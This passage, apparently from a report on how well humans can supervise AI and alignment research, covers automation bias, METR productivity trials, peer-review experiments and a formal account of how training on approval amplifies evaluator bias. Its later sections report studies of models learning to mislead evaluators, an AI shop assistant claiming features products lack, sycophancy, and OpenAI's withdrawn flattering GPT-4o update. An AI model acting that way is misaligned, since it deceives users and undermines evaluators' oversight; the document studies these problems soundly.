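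Finally, people tend to defer to machines. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people without it. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the medical research on this automation bias in 2012, and Bowkis and colleagues cite that review to support their worry about hurried reviewers. Reviewers who rely on the same aid will also tend to miss the same things.

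These laboratory effects may be smaller when evaluators are experts with time to think, and most of the experiments did not involve judging AI outputs. Kahneman and Klein also stress that such shortcuts are often useful. The remaining errors are still a concern because they may not cancel out.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

There is more direct evidence of experienced people misjudging what AI did for them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers working on large open-source projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the design. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI, and then the equivalent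 of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. Those who could mostly used Cursor, an AI-equipped code editor, with the Claude models of the time. The researchers measured

$$S=\frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI forbidden}}-1$$

Before starting, the programmers expected *S* to be −24%, or about a quarter less time. Afterwards they estimated it at −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a detailed description of the study predicted −39% and −38%, respectively.

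All three groups were wrong in the same direction, so pooling their opinions would not have helped. The programmers had reported the times behind the 19% figure, task by task, so they had supplied the information needed to reach the right answer, but they believed the opposite. The comparison was hard for them to make, though, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The trial doesn't explain the false impression. Perhaps watching a machine write code feels less like work than writing it, so people discount the time.

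The slowdown result is dated and may never have applied widely, since the trial studied experts working on mature projects with strict quality standards, using tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment with better tools in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports what went wrong with it. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits the figure was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But by then many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants admitted holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it would have helped most. METR thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early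 2026 than in the first trial, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much more.

People's impressions remain hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times faster. On questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both answers can be accurate, for instance if someone quickly builds a chart that they would never have bothered with before. But METR also looked closely at seven people who gave values of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

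A starker gap appeared in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It called the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Some of the difference is legitimate, because staff were estimating their own speed rather than the company's. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions, according to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

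### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Bias is one of several limits on what people can supervise. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) points out that developers use human judgement at every stage of aligning a model, from choosing its training data to watching it work, and that researchers have studied these judgements surprisingly little. The paper, which has several authors at AISI, names five bottlenecks.

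The first reason is that people's judgement is biased and depends on context, as most of the experiments above show. The second is that people hold different values and disagree about them. If two evaluators disagree about how blunt a model should be with a grieving user, averaging their ratings produces a compromise rather than a better estimate of the truth, and that compromise depends on which evaluators the developer hired.

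The third reason is that evaluators have limited attention and can review only so much work. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who found that programmers with AI produced 30% more code but no statistically significant increase in finished software. The average time to review a change rose from about 7 days to about 10.5. Reviewers could presumably have kept up by reading less carefully, but they would then probably have erred towards approval, because a reviewer who overlooks a fault will usually approve the work. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* raises a related problem for people auditing AI systems, who may see almost nothing but acceptable behaviour and find it hard to stay alert for the rare exception.

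The fourth bottleneck is limited counterfactual reasoning, or difficulty working out what would have happened otherwise. The programmers in METR's trial faced this when they estimated how long their work would have taken without AI. The fifth is expertise-limited verification. For example, a person rating a model's code may be unable to tell from reading it whether it will run.

Paying for more reviewers gets more work reviewed, and it may help with contested values if the new reviewers represent people the old ones did not.

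### What improves judgement

People can still learn to judge better, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Tetlock's later work. In forecasting tournaments that began in 2011, he and Barbara Mellers randomly assigned volunteers to receive a short training in probability or none, and to work alone or in teams. Training and teamwork both made forecasts more accurate. The questions were mostly about events within the next year or so, which made them easier than the long-range forecasts in his earlier study and gave the volunteers regular feedback.

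Training can also pass on skill that some people already have. When researchers asked the neonatal nurses how they recognised infections, the nurses couldn't say. The researchers then went through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They later turned these cues into a course for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely, but give no figures for how much it improved detection. The course was possible because experienced nurses could already spot the infections. A course on judging which alignment results will hold for superhuman models would need experts who can already do that, and nobody knows who they are.

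Averaging works well when errors fall on both sides of the truth. In 1907, Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing, taken from a competition at a livestock fair. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Some people guessed far too high and others far too low, but they had little reason to err in the same direction. A sign beside the ox suggesting 1,500 pounds might well have skewed the result. For the same reason, it is sensible to have reviewers record their scores before seeing anyone else's.

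Whether discussion should follow is less clear. AISI lists it as an open question, along with whether to give more weight to more confident evaluators. Discussion can expose a mistake that only one person noticed, but it can also spread a mistake to everybody. Weighting by confidence seems risky in fields where confident people are no more accurate. AISI also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence has been a poor guide in the past. This is better, but it requires knowing the right answers to enough past questions to identify those people.

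Structured procedures can also help. Kahneman and Klein describe loan approval as an unequivocal success for formulas, which made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer than loan officers had. Borrowers either repay or default, so a bank can test its formula against thousands of results. Where no such record exists, Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem. Before carrying out a plan, team members imagine that it has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and then take turns reading out their reasons. This lets people voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. The premortem seems well suited to a safety review and takes little time, but it can only reveal problems that someone on the team is able to imagine.

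Bowkis and colleagues consider several measures of this kind, including careful selection and training of judges and the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. They expect these measures to be insufficient for alignment research because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They may be dismissing the measures too quickly, since simple procedures have helped a lot in other fields. A stronger reason for doubt is that most of those successes come from fields where the answer eventually becomes known and people can see which procedure worked.

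Knowing about a bias might help too. In its 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. They knew about the programmers who had wrongly believed AI made them faster, and METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. But it says they may also have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's. The survey can't show which explanation is right because nobody timed their work.

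## How well do experts judge research?

Research is the fuzzy task with the best evidence on how well experts judge. Scientists routinely review one another's papers, and researchers occasionally run experiments on the process. The simplest experiment is to give the same paper to two groups of reviewers and see whether they agree. This measures noise well, but it can't detect a bias that both groups share. To detect a shared bias, experimenters need an answer the reviewers don't have, which they can get by planting it in the paper or by waiting to see how the research turns out.

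### Two committees for one paper

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits a 2014 experiment at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main places to publish machine-learning research. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the conference that year, sent about a tenth of the submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

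*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment on 882 papers in 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. It found no sign that reviewing had become more arbitrary, though many researchers had suspected it had. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, and again each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

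A disagreement rate of 23% may sound tolerable, but most papers are rejections, and committees can agree on many of those by luck. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery would disagree on a share of

$$2\times 0.227\times(1-0.227)=0.351$$

or 35%. The real committees therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement that a lottery would produce. The 23% also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, it rises to 27%. Agreement was weakest at the top. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention, the other set chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have put about one there.

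Some of the disagreement is harmless. After announcing the decisions, the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about the same paper. In 48% of the replies, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But in some cases one committee missed an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had found, which is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

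The scores from 2014 show how much of this is noise. Cortes and Lawrence treat the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as the sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *f* is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε* is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. Averaging the scores of more reviewers would reduce its effect. On these figures, the shared part accounts for 75% of the variance in an average of three corrected scores and 91% in an average of ten.

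But reviewers may be agreeing on something other than quality. Cortes and Lawrence imagine a conference that accepts papers according to how many references they contain. Its committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. They suggest that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, different mistakes may be better than shared ones, because a kind of paper that some reviewers wrongly dislike will then sometimes be accepted. Many rejected papers are also published elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence could trace 680, and 427 of those had appeared in other venues.

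Seven years after the conference, they also compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. This may be a little harsh, because citations are a crude measure of merit and any correlation tends to shrink when only high-scoring papers are included. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

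Authors know their papers best, but they are plainly biased about their chances. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people who submitted papers to a conference in 2021 to estimate the probability of acceptance. The question included the conference's recent acceptance rate, about 21%. The median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Predictions above 35% had no relation to the outcome. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution also disagreed roughly a third of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. Optimism can't explain this disagreement, which looks like noise, or at least like different ideas of what a contribution is.

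### Planted mistakes

Medical journals have tested reviewers more directly by hiding known mistakes in manuscripts. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it out for review. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the weaknesses, more found one or two, and many found none.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report on a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers, some of whom received training. The experimenters added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors per paper. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* adds that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found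 every error.

A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not bother to list the other eight, so these counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had the most reason to keep looking, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. Reviewers also miss real problems, not just artificial ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the gaps in reports of randomised trials.

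A bigger panel would catch more flaws, unless its members all miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of the nine errors. One reviewer would then find about 2.6 errors on average, and ten would find about 8.7 between them. Now suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing each of three fairly easy errors and an 8% chance of noticing each of six hard ones. One reviewer would still find about 2.6 on average, but ten would find only about 6.4 between them.

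The *BMJ* trial seems closer to the second case. In all three papers, the error reviewers detected most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. So the trial shows noise, because reviewers found different errors, and probably bias as well, because nearly all of them missed some of the same errors.

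Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, found ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that the training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* mentions that a training package at one journal had a slight benefit that disappeared within six months.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports a more encouraging result. In this trial, 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial used an online tool that took them through a checklist. They averaged 6.39 correct classifications out of nine, against 5.03 for the journals' usual review process. But they were mostly checking whether a report contained particular information, which is much more clear-cut than deciding whether its conclusion follows.

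### Predicting which ideas will work

Reviewers of a finished paper can at least see the results. People who choose what to work on, or which proposal to fund, have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers who study language processing to write proposals for new ways of prompting language models, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Another group of 79 researchers scored the proposals without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

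These judgements were noisy. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group placed near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel an idea seemed, and had almost no relation to whether it seemed feasible. The comparison may also have been unfair to the human researchers, since most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

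Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up on their earlier study in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up the results as short papers, which 58 reviewers scored, again without knowing whether the ideas came from the AI system or a person. The scores below are averages from before and after the ideas were carried out.

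| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores hardly changed except on the overall score. The AI scores fell more than the human scores on all four measures, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance.

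This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring a systematic misjudgement directly, because reviewers scored the same ideas before and after somebody had tried them. Scores for the AI proposals fell much further than scores for the other group, which would be unlikely if the first scores had only been noisy. The first reviewers seem to have overrated something that AI proposals had more of.

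Part of the reason may be that reviewers gave AI proposals credit for ambitious plans that nobody had yet tried to carry out. One AI proposal was praised for planning to have native speakers of several languages rate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then listed the lack of human ratings as a weakness. Six AI ideas but no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. But Si and colleagues got the same overall result after removing the six ideas, so they think a change in what reviewers looked at explains more. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed they would succeed when scoring an idea. Afterwards, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high running costs.

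The measurement isn't perfect. The second set of scores is also opinion, although reviewers now based the effectiveness score on experimental results. All the ideas were about prompting, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the AI ideas that people carried out started with unusually high scores: 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. If those scores were partly due to lucky reviewer assignments, they would have dropped on a second reading anyway. If we use the first study's averages as the starting point for both groups, the AI ideas fell about 1.1 points further than the human ones on effectiveness, instead of 1.8, which is still a large difference on this scale.

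The early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two methods from a published paper to experts and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks, so the answers could be checked against known results. Twenty-five experts took part, with five judging each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (49%). The researchers had chosen challenging pairs, so this figure doesn't mean that experts usually do no better than chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people guessing at random would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

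Most of the error here looks like noise, but Wen and colleagues also found a bias. When the more mathematical method in a pair was the worse one, the experts often chose it anyway. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a tool for searching papers, got 64% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It got only seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did, but its accuracy on the larger set suggests that the descriptions contain cues to what will work and that researchers haven't learned them, perhaps because no researcher sees thousands of such comparisons with their results.

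### What happens when someone repeats the study

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. In the original papers, 97% of the studies had statistically significant results. In the repetitions, 36% did, and the effects were on average about half as large.

Noise alone would have made some effects shrink and others grow by about as much, so a general fall points to a bias. A likely source is that journals prefer striking positive results, which researchers sometimes get by luck. The reviewers are only partly to blame. Even a reviewer who judged every manuscript perfectly on its contents would have approved many lucky results, because the unlucky ones were never submitted. Some of the 64% of original findings that failed to replicate may still be true. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues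 argued in 2016 that some of the replications had departed from the original methods, and that chance would make some replications of true findings fail.

Other psychologists could often predict which findings would replicate. Anna Dreber and colleagues set up a market in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated. For the 41 studies with results in time, the final market prices predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the traders. But 25 of the 41 replications failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 61% of the studies. The traders were too optimistic on average, putting the chance of success at about 55% when only 39% succeeded.

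A later prediction market was much more accurate. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and published the results in 2018. Thirteen replicated, or 62%. The average forecast was 63% in the market and 61% in a survey, and both were good predictors of which studies would fail. The experts showed hardly any shared bias in this case.

It's odd that a profession can publish findings and then bet against them successfully. One explanation is that a reviewer judges whether a paper is interesting and competent enough to publish, while a trader estimates how likely the effect is to appear again. Experts may know more about research than peer review reveals. The traders also had the advantage, which many judges of research lack, that someone was going to repeat the experiment and settle the bets.

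### When science corrects itself

Where checks are quick and people want to run them, errors don't last long. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to have arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, and asked other physicists to help look for a mistake. Within six months they had found a badly connected optical cable, and a separate experiment had measured the neutrinos travelling no faster than light.

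John Ioannidis argued in a 2012 paper that science can't be counted on to correct its own errors. Repeating a study can expose a false finding, but a biased repetition can confirm a false finding or discredit a true one. Often nobody repeats the study, and the false finding stays in the literature. Ioannidis thought that uncorrected errors might make up most of the evidence in circulation in several fields, including many areas of psychology. He also argued that a field's credibility can fall over time as well as rise. Bowkis and colleagues apply this to alignment research, which they say could be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given moment without anybody being able to tell.

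Their example of a field that went wrong is the luminiferous aether, which they say nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted despite a lack of supporting evidence. That is unfair to the physicists. By 1850, experiments had shown that light bends around obstacles, that two beams can cancel each other out, and that light travels more slowly in water than in air, all of which fitted the wave theory of light. Every other known wave travelled through something. Augustin Fresnel had also used the aether to predict how moving water would affect the speed of light, and Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements in 1851 matched his prediction.

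Belief in the aether seems to have been reasonable on the evidence, but the physicists were too confident in it. Michael Faraday had suggested in 1846 that light might not need an aether, and everyone knew it was a strange substance, stiff enough to carry extremely fast vibrations yet able to let the planets pass freely. Lord Kelvin still told an audience in 1884 that they could be sure it was real.

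The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 didn't settle the matter either. It looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the aether and found less than a twentieth of what was expected. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz saved the theory by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion. Lorentz's final version made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, so no measurement could decide between them. Physicists made another fuzzy judgement, which has held up very well, when they came to prefer Einstein's theory because it was simpler and didn't need an aether that nobody could detect.

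Psychology would have been a better example for the AISI paper, because psychologists had been warned in print that their studies were too small. In 1962 Jacob Cohen examined a year of papers in a leading psychology journal and calculated that a typical study had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Journals kept publishing undersized studies for another half century.

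## What happens when a model is trained on flawed approval?

When developers train a language model on the judgments of people who overrate certain qualities, such as polish, the model starts to produce more of those qualities. The harm depends partly on how strongly the training optimizes for approval, and mild optimization can do some good.

### Why training amplifies a bias

Call the approval that evaluators give an output *a*, its true quality *q* and the evaluators' bias *b*, so that for any output *y*

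$$a(y)=q(y)+b(y)$$

Evaluator bias does harm when it favours some outputs over others, because training depends only on how outputs compare. Evaluators who score everything half a point too high do no harm, since they still put the outputs in the right order.

Developers usually combine approval with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, partly because a model that chases a score without limit may end up writing gibberish that happens to score well. If the starting model produces output *y* with probability *π₀(y)* and the trained model produces it with probability *π(y)*, training tries to maximise

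$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,a(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average approval. The second measures the drift, and *β* sets how much the drift costs. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total, so *a(y)* − *β* ln(*π(y)*/*π₀(y)*) must have the same value for every output. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

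where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A smaller *β* means stronger optimisation. If one output's approval is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies the first output's probability relative to the second by 1.2 when *β* is 0.5, and by 2.7 when *β* is 0.1. Since approval is quality plus bias, a point of bias raises an output's probability as much as a point of quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on the same formula, although its *β* is the inverse of this one. The formula describes an ideal result that real training algorithms only approximate.

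### A model that learns to polish its mistakes

Suppose a model's answers can be correct or wrong, and plain or polished. Evaluators judge plain answers fairly, giving 0.6 to correct ones and 0.3 to wrong ones. Polish impresses them. It adds 0.2 to a correct answer and 0.6 to a wrong one, perhaps because it also hides the mistake. The formula then gives these results:

| Answer | Approval | Share at start | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 0.1 |
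|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, plain | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 39% | 15% |
| Correct, polished | 0.8 | 10% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Wrong, plain | 0.3 | 30% | 17% | 5% | under 1% |
| Wrong, polished | 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 35% | 62% |
| **Accuracy** | | **60%** | **65%** | **60%** | **38%** |
| **Mean approval** | | **0.56** | **0.64** | **0.73** | **0.83** |

Mild training on approval improves accuracy because correct answers start with a higher average approval (0.63) than wrong ones (0.45). The improvement comes mainly from removing plain mistakes. Once few of those remain, polished mistakes start to replace all other answers, because no other kind of answer gets higher approval. Accuracy peaks at about 65% when *β* is near 0.4, returns to its starting level by 0.2, and would be 13% at 0.05.

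Approval rises the whole way, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would miss the turn and conclude that the model at *β* = 0.1 was by far the best of the four. Finding the turn would take an answer key, which hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks lack.

The remaining mistakes also become harder to spot. A quarter of the wrong answers are polished at the start, just over half at *β* = 0.5, and more than 99% at *β* = 0.1. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI-generated alignment research, where optimising for approval would shift the errors towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

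Developers can produce the same effect without training the model, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest approval. In the example, accuracy rises from 60% to 72% with two answers to choose from, but falls to 35% with ten. This is because there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is a polished mistake, which then gets the highest approval and is kept.

The numbers are invented, and a small change to them reverses the result. If evaluators had given polished mistakes 0.7 instead of 0.9, accuracy at *β* = 0.1 would have been 81%, even though the evaluators would still have been badly biased. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Under weak optimisation, an undesirable kind of output becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives. Under strong optimisation, a few outputs with extreme scores can determine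 whether it becomes more common, whatever the averages are. For a real task, then, it is important to know whether the outputs evaluators rate highest are good, and measuring how often evaluators are right on typical outputs won't show that.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real evaluators. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could count mistaken approvals. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide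 whether it worked. The students could run it on their own test cases.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments. After training, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1%. A second version, trained with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, showed almost the same rise. For the programming task, approval of wrong programs rose by about 18 points, from 29.6% to 47.9%. Across the three set-ups, overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved.

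The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more test cases, so they weren't getting lazy. But after training, the arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. The programs had become harder to read, so people relied on tests, and the tests they wrote were too easy. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

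This last result follows fairly directly from how Wen and colleagues set up the training. They had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

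Researchers disagree about whether this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the software cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The model therefore often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

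Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings. They would be somewhat surprised if the missing endings explained most of the programming result.

A December 2025 version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that companies with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

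The second part of the reply is better than the first. A reward model that can't see the passage is a reasonable stand-in for an evaluator who can't check the answer, which is what makes a task hard to supervise. Hiding most of the passage from the model being trained is much harder to defend, because the worry is about a model that could have given the right answer but learned to give a persuasive one instead. The reading result shows what training can do when approval contains almost no information about correctness, but it is poor evidence about how often that happens.

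### A shop assistant that knows the answer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested models that sometimes did have the relevant information. In their simulated shop, an AI assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. In some scenarios the assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, in others that it lacks the feature, and in the rest it is told neither.

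Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. When a product lacked a feature, one model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, it made this claim 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. By this measure, the model was not much more confused about the facts after training, but its claims to customers depended far less on those facts.

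This answers part of the objection to the reading experiment, since a missing passage can't explain why an assistant denies what its own information states. But the experiment comes close to assuming the result. A customer who can't inspect the product will be happiest to hear that the cheapest one is perfect, and the researchers rewarded the assistant for that happiness. Customers who rated the assistant after the product arrived might have been far less pleased. The models were also small, and another AI model classified their claims.

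### Agreeing with the user

The best-documented effect of flawed approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found it in five AI assistants and looked for the cause in the human preferences used for training. According to a summary by Shapira and colleagues, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

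Shapira and colleagues measured how often such preferences end up in reward models. They took factual questions and added a hint from the user, such as a wrong answer followed by "but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user got a higher average reward.

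They then let a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the model agreed with the user's mistake more often on the large minority of questions where the reward favoured agreement, and corrected the user more often on the rest. A developer looking at the average could easily miss the questions where answers became less honest. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the increase in agreement disappears when the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, because there is hardly any agreement to amplify.

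Other recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites one 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and another in which models sided with both parties to a moral conflict, depending on whose version they heard. People can detect the second failure without knowing which party was right. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fabricated ones, which people do only slightly better than chance. The paper also raises the possibility, relevant to supervision in general, that more human correction could make a model worse if each round adds pressure to agree.

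The reason people reward agreement is less certain. An evaluator may know the user is mistaken but find a supportive answer kinder, or she may share the mistake and think the agreeable answer is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person is most likely to hold the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, feedback from a chatbot's ordinary users would be riskier than feedback from hired evaluators.

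### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI used feedback from ordinary users in this way and had to undo the result within days. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday the 27th and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

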